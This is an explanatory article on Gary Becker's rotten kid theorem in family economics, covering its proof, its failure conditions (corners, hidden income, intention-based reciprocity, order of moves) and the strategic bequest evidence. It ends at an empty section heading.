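# Becker's rotten kid theorem and the conditions under which it fails

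## What Becker claimed about selfish members of a generous family

According to the rotten kid theorem, if one member of a household cares about all the others and is rich enough to give money to each of them, even the selfish members do best for themselves by making the household as a whole as rich as they can. Gary Becker, a University of Chicago economist who applied economics to marriage and child-rearing, published the theorem in 1974, and economists have been working out when it holds ever since.

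In *An Economic Analysis of the Family*, Becker (1986) illustrated the claim with a mother who gives $200 to each of her two children, Tom and Jane. Tom could do something that would bring him $50 and cost Jane $100. He cares only about himself, and nobody would find out that he was responsible, but Becker argued that Tom would end up poorer if he did it.

The mother sees that Jane is short of money and that Tom has more than usual, so she gives less to Tom and more to Jane. But the family has also lost $50 overall. Becker assumes that each child's wellbeing is a normal good for the mother, something she buys more of when she has more to spend and less of when she has less, so she lets both children end up slightly worse off. In his figures, Tom's gift falls from $200 to less than $150, and Jane's rises to less than $300. If the new gifts are $140 and $290, each child ends up with $190, counting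 the $50 Tom made and the $100 Jane lost, and the mother pays out $30 more than she planned. Tom is $10 worse off because his gift fell by $60 and he made only $50.

The mother would make the same adjustment if Tom had found $50 in the street and a thief had taken $100 from Jane, so she doesn't need to be angry or even know what happened. Friedman stresses in *The Economics of Altruism* that the parent isn't punishing the child, since the transfers change in the same way whether the child, a stranger or nature caused the loss. Becker had earlier described the same adjustment as a form of insurance. If one member of the family loses half his income, the generous member gives him more and pays for it by cutting her own spending and her gifts to the others, so everyone bears part of the loss. This adjustment protects Jane from bad luck and also removes Tom's reason to hurt her.

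Tom does have to predict how his mother will respond to each thing he might do, and choose accordingly. Economists call this backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move so that each earlier player takes the later moves into account. In Becker's account, the mother doesn't need to think ahead like this, or to make a binding promise about later transfers, such as "whoever harms the other gets nothing this month". *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom 1989) includes the absence of such precommitment in its statement of the theorem. The mother only has to see how well off each child is and then divide her money as she likes best, provided that she has what Becker, borrowing a phrase from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, calls the "last word".

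The children in Becker's theorem remain selfish. In Friedman's example, a rotten kid would enjoy kicking his little sister. If the kick is worth $20 to him and she would give up $30 to avoid it, he refrains. If it is worth $30 to him and she would give up only $20 to avoid it, he kicks her, and the parent's later adjustments leave both of them better off than before. Becker accepted this kind of conclusion. He also acknowledged that selfish siblings would still quarrel a lot, because each wants larger gifts and will try to persuade the parents of his own merits.

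### The claim in 1974 and in 1981

The theorem first appeared in *A Theory of Social Interactions* (Becker, 1974), an article about how people's wellbeing depends on other people. Becker defined the head of a family, regardless of sex or age, as the member, if there is one, who transfers general purchasing power to all the others because she cares about their welfare. The others may be children, a spouse or more distant relatives, and they may be entirely selfish. "Kid" is a convenient word for any of them.

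Economists represent a person's preferences by assigning each bundle of goods a number, called utility, that is higher for bundles he prefers. A selfish kid's utility depends only on his own consumption. The head's utility depends on her own consumption and on each kid's utility. Family income is the total that all members earn or otherwise receive before the head makes any transfers.

Becker concluded that, once a family has a head, the "other members also are motivated to maximize family income and consumption", even when each cares only for his own consumption. He credited the theorem's name to the family of the economist Robert Barro. The claim covers sacrifices as well as temptations. A selfish kid who could give up $50 to raise his brother's income by $100 will do so, because the head will make sure he shares in the gain. If the brother would gain exactly $50, the selfish kid has no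 reason to prefer either choice.

Becker put the result in the language of Adam Smith, who had argued that a market leads self-interested traders "by an invisible hand" to serve ends they never intended. In the family, if one member loves the others enough, they will all act as if they loved everyone, so the household needs less love than one might expect. In a footnote, Becker distinguished this result from Ronald Coase's better-known argument, which implies that family members who can bargain at negligible cost will always find side payments that make the family as well off as possible. The head of Becker's family makes the side payments without any bargaining, which is why he described her responses as "automatic".

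In *A Treatise on the Family* (1981), Becker restated the theorem in a single sentence, which Pollak (2002) quotes in full in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*. It begins, "Each beneficiary, no matter how selfish, maximizes the family income of his benefactor", and concludes that each beneficiary thereby takes account of all the effects of his actions on the other beneficiaries. Pollak remarks that a reader might suspect Pollak of leaving out the hypotheses, but Becker gave none in the statement itself.

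Economists have read Becker's 1981 sentence in two ways. On the income reading, kids choose whatever makes family income as large as possible. On the first-best reading, they choose the actions that lead to the head's first best, which is the outcome she would pick if she controlled everyone's actions as well as the transfers. Bergstrom (1989) states the theorem in terms of income, while Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, states it in terms of the first best.

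When income is the only thing anyone cares about, the readings coincide, since the head's first best then requires the largest possible family income. Otherwise they can differ. A son who takes every night shift on offer brings in the most money, but a mother who cares about his happiness might well prefer that he slept. Becker's own examples in the *Treatise* already go beyond income. He wrote that a selfish family member will eat with his fingers only if he values doing so more than the others value avoiding the disgust it causes, and that disgust is not counted in anyone's earnings. Becker was trying to establish something much closer to the first-best reading, though he worded the theorem in terms of income.

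The first-best reading also connects the theorem to efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available change would make one member better off without making another worse off. The head's first best must be efficient, because she values everyone's wellbeing and would already have made any change that helped one member and harmed nobody. An efficient outcome need not be her first best, because a family has many efficient outcomes, which can divide the benefits very differently. But Dijkstra reports, without printing the proof, that when the kids act first and the head gives afterwards, the outcome is efficient if and only if it is the head's first best. If he is right, such a family cannot reach an efficient compromise between the head's wishes and the kids', because any outcome other than the one she likes best is inefficient.

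### A family with one set of preferences

Becker's larger purpose was to explain how a family could act like a single consumer. Economists predict what a consumer will buy by assuming that he has consistent preferences and a budget, and they had long treated households the same way. As Pollak recounts, Paul Samuelson had pointed out in 1956 that the purchases of a household with several members look like those of one consistent person only under very restrictive conditions. Samuelson suggested that a family might meet them if it kept reallocating income among its members according to some consensus about what each deserved. Becker complained in another footnote to the 1974 article that nobody had explained where the consensus came from.

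In Becker's model, the head of the family in effect spends the whole family's income, because she gives a kid less when he earns money and more when he loses it. She divides the total according to her own preferences. An economist can therefore use her utility function and the family's combined budget to predict how the family will respond to a change in prices or income. The rotten kid theorem adds that the other members have a reason to enlarge that budget and none to work against it. "Armed with this theorem," Becker wrote, "I do not need to dwell on the preferences of non-heads."

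Becker emphasized that every member is free to act as he likes, so the head is not a dictator. The family reaches the outcome she prefers because she gives voluntarily. Becker argued that she would leave everyone's consumption unchanged even if she gained the power to dictate it.

The model also implies that it makes no difference which member of the family earns the money. If $1,000 of yearly income moves from the head to her husband, she gives him $1,000 less and both consume what they did before, as long as she was giving him at least that much. Following Barro, Becker applied the same reasoning to public debt. When a government borrows now and taxes the next generation to repay, parents who were already planning bequests leave larger ones, and neither generation ends up richer or poorer.

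Becker's 1974 analysis of the family begins with a couple, one of whom cares about the other without being cared for in return, and then extends to parents, children, grandparents and other kin. Most of his domestic illustrations concern spouses. The head turns down a job in another city if the other spouse would lose more from the move than it brings in. He reads in bed only if the reading is worth more than the sleep his wife loses, and in that case he more than makes it up to her. Becker's head is usually the husband, though he notes that it could equally be the wife, and Pollak observes that this puts the wife in the position of the selfish kid. Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, adds that Becker had in mind couples in which one adult earns far more than the other.

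Becker calls the head of the family an altruist. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum took this to mean someone who gives other people's interests as much weight as her own, and objected that many husbands don't do this. Pollak replies that a head can give most of the weight to her own interests and still count as an altruist in Becker's model, as long as she cares enough about the others to give them money.

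In another respect, Becker's definition is stricter than ordinary usage, because his altruist wants for each family member whatever that member wants for himself. A wife who wishes her husband would go jogging when he would rather watch television is not altruistic in this sense, so Pollak prefers the term "deferential". Becker knew that parents often care about particular things, such as their children's schooling, and he warned in 1974 that this could change his conclusions a good deal.

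Becker also extended the argument beyond the household. In his 1974 article, he treated a charitable person and everyone she gives to as a "synthetic" family with the same properties. Collins (2011) describes in *Rotten kids and altruism* how Becker applied the reasoning to unrelated people in 1976. In the example, an egoist could raise his income by $800, but doing so would cost an altruist who gives him money $5,000. He declines because she would then cut her gifts to him by more than $800.

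That example works only if she was already giving him more than $800. The head can cut a kid's transfer to zero, but she cannot go further and take money from him, even if she would like to. Economists call this situation a corner. Collins doubts that Becker's argument holds in larger groups when this can happen, because one altruist among ten people can give each of them very little, so none of them has much to lose. The problem is less pressing in a family with a rich parent and two children, such as Tom and Jane's.

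The theorem therefore holds only under strict assumptions. The simplest version, which Bergstrom proves, assumes that there is a single good (money or what it buys), that each kid's wellbeing is a normal good for the head, that she is rich enough to give to every kid whatever they do, and that she makes her transfers after they have acted. Bergstrom also showed that the theorem still holds when kids care about other things, provided that their actions cannot change the rate at which money moves wellbeing from one member to another. In the enlarged edition of the *Treatise* (1991), Becker responded to his critics by adding the assumptions that there is a single period, that people can buy and sell every good (which excludes leisure), and that nobody bargains, threatens or makes commitments.

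Pollak finds this list so restrictive that he doubts the theorem's relevance. He also suspects that Becker chose it to exclude the counterexamples his critics had already found, without checking that the theorem could be proved from it. The second complaint is a fair criticism of the 1991 list, but it doesn't apply to Bergstrom's version of the theorem, which states every assumption and gives a short proof. Bergstrom is about as critical of the theorem's relevance as Pollak is, and judges that it fails in models that make only "slight concessions toward realism".

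## Why the theorem holds when money is all that matters

The rotten kid theorem has a short proof for a family whose members want only money or what it buys. In his encyclopedia entry on the theorem, Bergstrom models such a family as a two-stage game. Everyone acts in the first stage, and the head makes her transfers in the second. The kids look ahead to the transfers when they decide how to act, so the proof begins with the second stage and works backward.

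### The proof in two stages

The head is member 0 and the selfish kids are members 1 to n. Each member chooses an action, such as taking a job, minding the baby or borrowing the car, and a is the list of everyone's actions. Member i's income before any transfers is mᵢ(a), which can depend on other members' actions as well as his own. Family income, m(a), is the sum of all members' incomes, including the head's.

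Family member i consumes an amount xᵢ, and each kid's utility equals his own consumption. The head's utility, u(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ), increases whenever anyone in the family, including her, consumes more.

By the second stage, the members have acted and the family has some total amount, y, to live on. The head considers all the ways of dividing y and picks the one she likes best. Let xᵢ(y) be member i's portion in that division. Friedman describes how an altruist arrives at it. She goes on giving as long as another dollar for the kid is worth more to her than another dollar for herself, and she stops when the two are worth the same. Kid i already has mᵢ(a), so she gives him the difference:

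xᵢ(m(a)) − mᵢ(a)

In the first stage, kid i works out what he will have to spend. He adds his own income to the transfer, and his own income cancels out:

mᵢ(a) + [xᵢ(m(a)) − mᵢ(a)] = xᵢ(m(a))

Kid i will consume xᵢ(m(a)), the amount the head wants him to have when the family's total income is m(a), no matter who earned it. Bergstrom assumes that every member's consumption is a normal good for the head, so xᵢ(y) rises whenever y does. Kid i, like the other kids, therefore has the most to spend when he chooses the action that maximizes family income. The head also chooses her own action to maximize family income, since a larger total leaves more for herself and for the people she cares about.

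Bergstrom also assumes that incomes vary continuously with actions and that each member chooses from a closed and bounded set, which ensures that a largest possible family income exists. The family may still fail to reach it, even if everyone wants to, because each kid controls only his own action. Suppose two kids, Tom and Jane, could earn 15 each by running a market stall together, but either would lose 3 by turning up alone. If each expects the other to stay at home, both stay at home, although both would be better off at the stall. Since they want the same thing, they should be able to solve this problem by agreeing beforehand to go.

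### A family with 150 to share

An example with three people shows how the proof works. A parent has an income of 110, and her children, Tom and Jane, have 20 each. The parent prefers equal shares, as she always would if her utility were the product of everyone's consumption. Family income is 150, so she gives each child 30 and all three end up with 50.

Tom can now make 6 in a way that costs Jane 12. If he does, family income falls to 144 and the parent brings everyone to 48. She gives Tom 22 instead of 30, so he would gain 6 but lose 8, and he decides against it. If he could instead give up 6 to bring Jane 12, family income would rise to 156 and the parent would bring everyone to 52. She would raise Tom's transfer to 38, which would cover the 6 he gave up and leave him 2 better off, so he would do it.

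| What Tom does | Incomes of parent, Tom and Jane | Family income | Transfers to Tom and Jane | Each ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 110, 20, 20 | 150 | 30, 30 | 50 |
| Gains 6 at a cost of 12 to Jane | 110, 26, 8 | 144 | 22, 40 | 48 |
| Gives up 6 to bring Jane 12 | 110, 14, 32 | 156 | 38, 20 | 52 |

In this family, Tom bears a third of any loss and enjoys a third of any gain, no matter whose income changes first. Friedman gives general limits on how much the transfer changes. If a change brings the altruist $5 and costs the beneficiary $3, the altruist raises the transfer by at least $3 but less than $5, so both come out ahead. With three equal shares, the increase would be about $3.67.

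The theorem does not require equal shares. A parent who prefers to keep half of family income and give each child a quarter would leave Tom with 37.50 if he did nothing and 36 if he harmed Jane. He would lose 1.50 instead of 2, so he would still have a reason not to harm her.

The proof needs the assumption about normal goods because Tom's portion must rise with family income. Some parents might make sure that each child has exactly 50 and spend the rest on themselves. Tom would then have 50 whether or not he harmed Jane, so if he were selfish he would have no reason to spare her. Another parent might give each child 49 when the family has 144 but only 48 when it has 150, because she develops expensive tastes as the family gets richer. Tom would then gain by making the family poorer. Such a parent can still be an altruist, since she likes her children to have more when nothing else changes.

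Because money is the only good, Tom can judge every action by one sum, his income plus his transfer. If he also cared how many hours he worked, that sum would no longer measure how well off he was, and he might gain by working less. The order of moves matters too, because the transfer depends on the incomes that the kids' actions have produced. If the parent had handed over the 30 beforehand and could not adjust it, Tom would take the 6 at Jane's expense and end up with 56.

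### How rich the head must be

The proof assumes that the parent can always bring Tom's money to the amount she wants him to have, so it fails at a corner, where he already has more than that.

Suppose Tom can gain 40 at a cost of 60 to the parent. He would then have 60, the parent 50 and Jane 20. Equal shares of the remaining 130 would be about 43 each, but the parent would have to take almost 17 from Tom, which she cannot do. She therefore gives him nothing and shares her own money with Jane so that they have 35 each. Tom ends up with 60 instead of 50, and the family is 20 poorer. Collins's *Altruists and the knowledge problem* describes this as the situation in which an egoist is willing to harm the altruist who supports him.

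The parent was giving Tom 30 before the temptation came along, so it is not enough that every kid receives a transfer today. Bergstrom requires that xᵢ(m(a)) be greater than mᵢ(a) for each kid and for every list of actions the family could choose. The parent must be rich enough that she would still want to give Tom something after the worst thing he could do.

If Tom can take 40 at a cost of 60 to the parent, she needs an income of more than 160 to meet this condition. Suppose she has 170. If Tom behaves, everyone ends up with 70. If he takes the money, family income falls to 190 and everyone ends up with about 63. That is more than the 60 Tom would have on his own, so the parent would still be giving him a little, and he loses by taking the money.

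Bergstrom's condition is sufficient for the proof but stronger than this family needs. A parent with 150 fails it, because she would stop giving to Tom if he took the 40. But Tom would then have only 60 to live on, compared with about 63 if he refrained, so the threat of losing the whole transfer is enough to deter him, even though the parent would have nothing further to withhold.

In a case like this, Tom gives in to temptation if it is worth more to him than the transfer he would lose. When the parent has 110, the transfer is 30. Tom would take 31 for himself even if it cost the parent 100, because he would then have 51 without her help. The transfer depends on the parent's generosity as well as her wealth. If she has 110 but prefers to keep half of family income for herself, she gives each child only 17.50, and Tom would harm the others for a gain of 18.

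The same arithmetic explains why Collins doubts that one altruist can restrain a large group. If the parent has nine kids instead of two, each with 20, equal shares come to 29, so each kid receives 9. A kid who could make 6 at a cost of 12 to somebody else would refrain, because he would end up with 28.40 instead of 29. A kid who could make 10 at a cost of 12 would go ahead, because he would have 30 without a transfer.

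Collins also illustrates the weakness by reversing the figures in Becker's example, so that the egoist gains $5,000 and the altruist loses $800. He is right that the egoist would go ahead, but the theorem predicts this too, because a selfish beneficiary does whatever makes the total largest and the two of them would have $4,200 more between them. The theorem fails at the corner only when the kid's gain is smaller than the harm he does but larger than the transfer he would lose.

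Bergstrom's condition has to hold for the victim as well as for the kid who is tempted. Suppose Jane earns 100, while the parent still has 110 and Tom 20. Jane already has more than an equal share, so the parent gives her nothing and shares her own money with Tom, leaving them with 65 each. If Tom now makes 6 at a cost of 12 to Jane, she has 88. That is still more than an equal share, so the parent again gives her nothing, and Tom and the parent end up with 68 each. Tom gains 3 by harming Jane, which he would not do if she were poor, even though he receives a transfer throughout.

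### What the head has to see

The formula for the transfer includes each member's income but not how he came by it. This is why, as Friedman pointed out, the parent doesn't need to know who did the harm. She does need to know how well off each kid is. If Tom can hide the 6 he made at Jane's expense, the parent thinks that he still has 20 and that the family has 138 in all. She tries to bring everyone to 46, so she gives Tom 26 and Jane 38. With his hidden 6, Tom ends up with 52, which is 2 more than if he had left Jane alone, so he has a reason to harm her.

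Friedman writes that the parent must observe "how happy the two kids are", which is a broader requirement than checking their bank balances. When money is the only good, the two are equivalent if the parent has complete information. A parent who notices that Tom is living unusually well has the information she needs, even if she has never seen his bank balance.

### A parent who repays intentions

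The head in the proof considers only outcomes, but experiments have found that subjects also respond to other people's intentions. Netzer and Schmutzler (2010), in *Rotten Kids with Bad Intentions*, keep Becker's order of moves but replace his altruist with a person who wants to reward kindness and punish unkindness. They find that almost all of the theorem's attractive properties disappear.

Their model has two players. The selfish one, who corresponds to the kid, moves first, and the other, who corresponds to the parent, responds. In the version that they use for their examples, the parent's utility is

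her own material payoff + y × k × λ

Here k measures how kindly she treats the kid, λ (lambda) measures how kindly she believes he meant to treat her, and y is the weight she puts on repaying him. Both k and λ can be negative. She enjoys being generous to him if she thinks he meant well, but if she thinks he meant badly, she enjoys making him worse off and will give up some of her own money to do it. If λ is zero, she looks after only her own material interests.

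Kindness in the model is measured against a standard of what the other person deserves, which Netzer and Schmutzler call the equitable payoff. They find the parent's by considering all the outcomes the kid could bring about, given how she responds. They exclude any outcome if another of these would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the examples, the equitable payoff is halfway between the parent's highest and lowest payoffs among the remaining outcomes. The kid is kind if he means to leave her with more than this and unkind if he means to leave her with less. The main result holds for any standard strictly between the highest and lowest payoffs.

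The kid's plan depends on how he expects the parent to respond, so she has to form a belief about what he expects. In equilibrium, his expectation and her belief are both correct.

Netzer and Schmutzler prove that neither player is ever kind in such an equilibrium, and that both are strictly unkind whenever their material interests conflict. The selfish kid chooses the action that gives him the most. Among outcomes where neither player could gain without hurting the other, any that is better for him is worse for the parent, so the one he likes best leaves her with the least. That is below her equitable payoff, so λ is negative. The parent understands this and has no wish to be generous in return, so k is negative too. The result extends to games with many rounds of moves.

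A later version of the paper, *Explaining Gift-Exchange* (Netzer and Schmutzler, 2013), concentrates on firms and workers but also explains why the theorem fails when a parent cares about intentions. A rotten kid who raises family income because he expects a reward is acting selfishly, so such a parent doesn't reward him for it.

Suppose Tom can give up 6 to bring the parent 12. An altruistic parent with 110 would make sure he ended up with 52 instead of 50, so he would make the sacrifice. Now suppose she cares only about her own money and repaying intentions. If Tom could rely on her to give him 8 in return, he would profit by 2, so she would see no kindness in the gift and would keep the 8. If he expects less than 6 in return, the sacrifice leaves him worse off and he doesn't make it. Netzer and Schmutzler analyze a gift-exchange game with this structure and find no gift and no repayment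 in any equilibrium. The parent might well repay a gift that left Tom worse off, because he would have meant it kindly, but she would never repay enough for him to profit from giving it.

The selfish player can still have reason to behave better than he would toward a selfish partner, because he wants to avoid punishment. Netzer and Schmutzler show this in an example with a firm in the kid's place and a worker in the parent's. A project is worth 3 to the firm if it succeeds. The firm first offers the worker a bonus, to be paid if the project succeeds. The worker then chooses an effort, e, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success and costs him e². Netzer and Schmutzler compute an equilibrium for several values of y, the weight that the worker puts on repaying the firm's intentions.

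| Weight on intentions (y) | Bonus | Effort | Firm's material payoff | Worker's material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.38 |

When y rises from 0 to 2, the firm raises the bonus by more than half and the worker works as hard as he can. Their combined payoff rises from 1.69 to 2, the most the project can yield after the cost of effort. But the firm's payoff falls by almost half. It pays the larger bonus because the worker would otherwise punish it by slacking, though he still regards the bonus as unkind. As y grows without limit, he eventually takes the entire gain.

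Full efficiency in the last row depends on the upper limit on effort. With a bonus of 2.38, even a selfish worker would choose the maximum effort, and the reciprocal worker doesn't want to punish the firm enough to do less. When a selfish worker would choose an effort between the limits, the reciprocal worker chooses less. He and the firm would then both be materially better off if he worked slightly harder, so the outcome is inefficient. The same reasoning applies to a parent whose own interests would lead her to do something for the kid, but who does less because she resents his motives.

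In Netzer and Schmutzler's two-stage games, a selfish player also does at least as well with an altruistic partner as with a selfish one, and at least as well with a selfish partner as with one who rewards or punishes him for his intentions. A rotten kid therefore does at least as well with an altruistic parent as with either of the other two kinds.

Whether this describes real families well depends heavily on what counts as kind. Netzer and Schmutzler discuss a model by Florian Englmaier and Stephen Leider in which a worker treats anything above his outside option as a gift. He is grateful even though the firm only wants to make money, and the firm profits from his gratitude. By analogy, a parent who expected nothing of Tom might be touched by the sacrifice of 6 and repay him generously, even though Tom made it to be repaid. In Matthew Rabin's earlier work on intentions, both players can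 be kind to each other in equilibrium when both care about repaying each other, but then the kid is no longer selfish.

An experiment by Verena Utikal and Urs Fischbacher, which Netzer and Schmutzler cite, provides some evidence that people give little credit for profitable good deeds. Subjects judged a profit-maximizing firm whose decisions affected a third party. When the firm was dominant and the benefits were small, they saw benefits to the third party as unintended and harms as fully intended. The pattern reversed when the benefits were large enough and disappeared when the firm had little economic standing. The experiment also differs from the model in that subjects judged effects on someone else, whereas the parent responds to what the kid has done to her.

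Netzer and Schmutzler accept that people commonly care about both outcomes and intentions. In the 2010 version, they point out that the parent's material payoff could include altruism and the result about mutual unkindness would still hold. A mother might therefore compensate Tom for his sacrifices because she wants him to be well off, and still resent that he made them for the money. Netzer and Schmutzler leave the question of how the two motives combine to future research.

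## Why the giver must move last

The parent in the proof deters Tom because she decides on his gift after he has acted. Becker did not discuss the order of moves in his early articles on the subject. According to Dijkstra, Jack Hirshleifer was the first to point out that the order matters, in a 1977 comment called "Shakespeare vs. Becker on Altruism".

### King Lear's mistake

Hirshleifer's example was King Lear, who in Shakespeare's play divides his kingdom between two of his daughters, Goneril and Regan. He keeps a hundred knights and expects to live with each daughter in turn. Once the daughters have the land, they refuse to house his knights and shut him out in a storm. Lear starts out rich enough to give both of them a great deal, as Becker's theorem requires, but after giving the kingdom away he has nothing left to withhold when they mistreat him.

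Collins summarizes Hirshleifer's argument that if the selfish person moves last, he will probably take advantage of the altruist, so the altruist should be less generous from the start. Children usually move last because they outlive their parents, so a parent needs something like a legal system that enforces wills to be able to move last.

Hirshleifer also showed that the theorem is powerful when the altruist does move last, and that she may end up richer than a selfish person would. Suppose that in the family from the proof, where the parent has 110 and each child 20, Tom can make 6 at a cost of 70 to the parent. A selfish parent gives nothing whatever Tom does, so he takes the 6 and she ends up with 40. An altruistic parent who prefers equal shares gives away 60 and still ends up with 50. Tom does not harm her, because equal shares would then leave him with less than 29 instead of 50.

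Becker called Hirshleifer's comments perceptive. He added that the mechanism can work only among a small number of relatives or neighbours.

### Tom and Jane with the order reversed

In the proof's example, Tom can make 6 at a cost of 12 to Jane. When the parent moves last, Tom refrains and everyone ends up with 50.

If she instead gives each child 30 at the start of the year and cannot change the gifts afterwards, Tom takes the 6. He ends up with 56, Jane with 38 and the parent with 50.

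A parent who looks ahead knows that Tom will take the 6 no matter what she gives him, so she gives him 22 and Jane 40.

| When the parent gives | What Tom does | Transfers to Tom and Jane | Parent, Tom and Jane end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Leaves Jane alone | 30, 30 | 50, 50, 50 |
| First, without foresight | Takes the 6 | 30, 30 | 50, 56, 38 |
| First, with foresight | Takes the 6 | 22, 40 | 48, 48, 48 |

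The mother's foresight protects Jane from most of the harm, but the family is still 6 poorer. Tom is worse off too, since he would have had 50 if his mother had moved last. He would gladly promise to leave Jane alone in return for a gift of 30, but once he had the money he would gain by breaking the promise.

Dijkstra proves the general result for one parent and one kid. Let x be how much the kid does of something, b₁(x) its effect on his own income and b₀(x) its effect on the parent's. If he already has a gift of y, his total is y + b₁(x), and he increases x until a little more would bring him nothing:

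b₁′(x) = 0

The parent's first best requires the largest family income, which the family reaches when a little more would bring the two of them nothing between them:

b₀′(x) + b₁′(x) = 0

Both conditions can hold at once only if a small change in x has no effect on the parent's income at that point. Suppose Tom gains 10x − x² from borrowing his mother's car for x hours, which costs her 4x. With a fixed gift, he borrows it for 5 hours, which brings him 25 and costs her 20, so the family gains 5. If she gives last, he borrows it for 3 hours, which brings him 21 and costs her 12, so the family gains 9.

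If Tom's choice affected only himself, the parent could safely give first. When kids choose how hard to work, giving first can even be better.

### What a promise can add

A parent can give last without promising anything, as Becker's does. She moves when her decision becomes final, which may be long before the money arrives. If she sets up a trust that will pay each child 30 in ten years, and she cannot alter it, she has already moved. Tom can then take the 6 tomorrow without losing any of his 30.

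The parent could instead commit to a rule, such as "Tom gets 30 if he leaves Jane alone and nothing if he doesn't". Tom's total would then fall from 50 to 26 if he harmed Jane. But the rule is unnecessary here, because he already leaves her alone to avoid losing 2. It would also be hard to enforce, since a parent who prefers equal shares would still want to give Tom 22 after he misbehaved.

Rules are more useful at a corner. When Tom could gain 40 at a cost of 60 to the parent, he ended up with 60, and the parent and Jane with 35 each. If the parent could bind herself to pay Tom 41 for forgoing that gain, he would have 61, and she and Jane could share the remaining 89, leaving all three better off. But once Tom had forgone the gain, she would prefer to give him only 30, so he has no reason to trust a promise she can break.

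*Samaritan vs. Rotten Kid*, an earlier version of Dijkstra's article (2002), describes a different qualification by Pollak. He argued that the parent can reach her first best only by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer that specifies both what the kid must do and what she will give him. The economist Donald Cox added that the kid must prefer this offer to refusing it, and he called that case "altruism". If the kid would rather refuse, the parent has to offer him at least what he could get on his own, which Cox called "exchange". The payment of 41 is close to an exchange, because Tom could have 60 without his mother's help but only 50 under her first best.

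In *King Lear's dilemma*, Chami (1996) studied families whose members have different information and compared a parent who commits in advance with one who moves last. Chami found that the parent does better by committing.

### Buying attention with a bequest

Parents often want more from their children than good behaviour toward the rest of the family. In *The Strategic Bequest Motive*, Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers (1985) consider a parent who loves her children and also wants their attention. They show that giving last may do nothing to encourage their attention.

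A widow has $80 and her only son, Tom, has $20. She prefers equal shares, so she gives him $30. Tom enjoys visiting her twice a month. He would need $3 to make up for the nuisance of a third visit, and she would pay up to $9 for it, so both would be better off if she paid him $5 to come. But she decides on his gift after the visits, by comparing what another dollar is worth to each of them. If a third visit doesn't change that comparison, she gives him $30 either way. Tom expects this, so he visits only twice.

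In other families, the gift might rise or fall with the number of visits. Bernheim and colleagues argue that even then the child would choose the parent's preferred amount of attention only by accident. They concluded that the theorem holds only when people's well-being depends on money alone. Bergstrom's later work shows that this condition is stricter than necessary, but giving last still doesn't solve Tom's mother's problem.

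She might threaten to leave Tom nothing unless he visits more often. But she loves him far more than she loves anyone else who could inherit, so if she names a stranger in her will, she has every reason to rewrite it quietly, and Tom knows this. She could threaten to spend the money on herself instead, but no one else would hold her to that.

The threat becomes more believable if the mother has a second child, Jane, whom she loves as much as Tom. Leaving everything to Jane would not be a great sacrifice for the mother, and she would hesitate to break a promise to her daughter. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that a parent needs at least two "credible beneficiaries", people or institutions she could plausibly leave most of her estate to.

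In their model, the parent first fixes the total she will leave, perhaps by keeping her wealth in a house or another asset she cannot easily spend. She then sets a standard of attention for each child. Those who meet their standards divide the estate in proportions she chose beforehand, and the others get nothing. If none do, the child who came closest inherits everything. With an estate of 60 and equal shares, Tom and Jane inherit 30 each if both visit often enough. If only Jane does, she inherits all 60.

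The parent can therefore keep demanding more attention until each child would be almost as happy to give up the inheritance. In Becker's family, by contrast, a selfish kid always shares in what the family gains from his good behaviour. The bequest model also has equilibria in which one child stops trying and the others comply, though Bernheim and colleagues argue that these can be ignored. A cautious parent could make them less likely by asking for slightly less attention, so that every child clearly gains by complying.

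The parent still hands over the money last, but she commits to the rule before the children act. This changes what happens if a government takes $1,000 from a child and gives it to his parent. Becker's parent gives it all back, but a parent who is buying attention treats it as extra wealth and may spend only a small part on her children, so the child ends up poorer.

### Do children visit parents who have more to leave?

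Bernheim and colleagues tested their theory with a US government survey that began in 1969 with more than 11,000 people aged 58 to 63. They selected 1,166 married couples who had children but none living at home, and scored each couple by how often the children visited or telephoned. A child in touch weekly counted four times as much as one in touch monthly, and a couple scored 1 if all their children were in touch weekly. The average score in 1969 was 0.54.

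They then compared wealth that parents could leave to their children, such as houses and savings, with pensions and social security, which end when the parents die. Either kind of wealth might help to pay for travel and telephone calls, but parents can use only houses and savings to induce their children to keep in touch. In families with two or more children, moving $10,000 per child from pensions into houses and savings was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in contact. The estimate was more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

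In families with several children, sick parents with little to leave had less contact with their children than healthier parents did, while sick parents with more to leave had more. The estimated dividing line was about $10,000 per child. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that a child may value a bequest more when he expects to receive it sooner.

In families with only one child, parents with more to leave had less contact with their child. Bernheim and colleagues regarded the difference between these families and larger ones as their best evidence, because they could think of no other explanation for it. They called the case for their theory "compelling", which seems too strong. If an only child knows that he will inherit anyway, his parents' houses and savings should affect his visits no more than their pensions do. But the two kinds of wealth had significantly different effects in one-child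 families, and they admitted that their model could not explain this. Whatever caused those different effects could also have affected the results for larger families.

The main result also depended on the statistical method. A simple comparison showed no clear relationship between contact and the wealth parents had to leave, and the relationship became negative after adjusting for other characteristics of the parents. Bernheim and colleagues worried that affectionate families might both visit more and save more for the children, so they replaced each couple's actual wealth with the wealth predicted from its lifetime earnings. This works only if earnings affect visits solely through wealth. But high earners tend to have children who also earn more, and those children may live farther away. The researchers included pension wealth to account for such differences, but they did not include the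 children's own incomes. When they tried to follow the same couples over time, the results made no sense, and the data on letters from children supported the main result much less strongly than the data on visits and calls.

Perozek (1998) returned to the question in *A Reexamination of the Strategic Bequest Motive*. Another difficulty for the theory is that most parents leave their children equal amounts. Equal bequests do not refute the theory, because a parent whose threat works never has to carry it out. But the theory doesn't explain why the shares should be equal when the children differ.

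There is better evidence that children who help their parents inherit more. Bernheim and colleagues cite a 1970 study of almost 1,000 estates in Cleveland, in which children who had looked after their parents often received the largest share. In *Bequests and Informal Long-Term Care*, Groneck (2017) found from interviews about older Americans who had died that children who had cared for a parent were more likely to inherit and inherited more. Those who provided more care than their siblings received a larger share of the estate. The parents may have announced a rule beforehand, but they may also have been grateful or wanted to make up for a daughter's lost earnings.

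### How a parent can keep the last word

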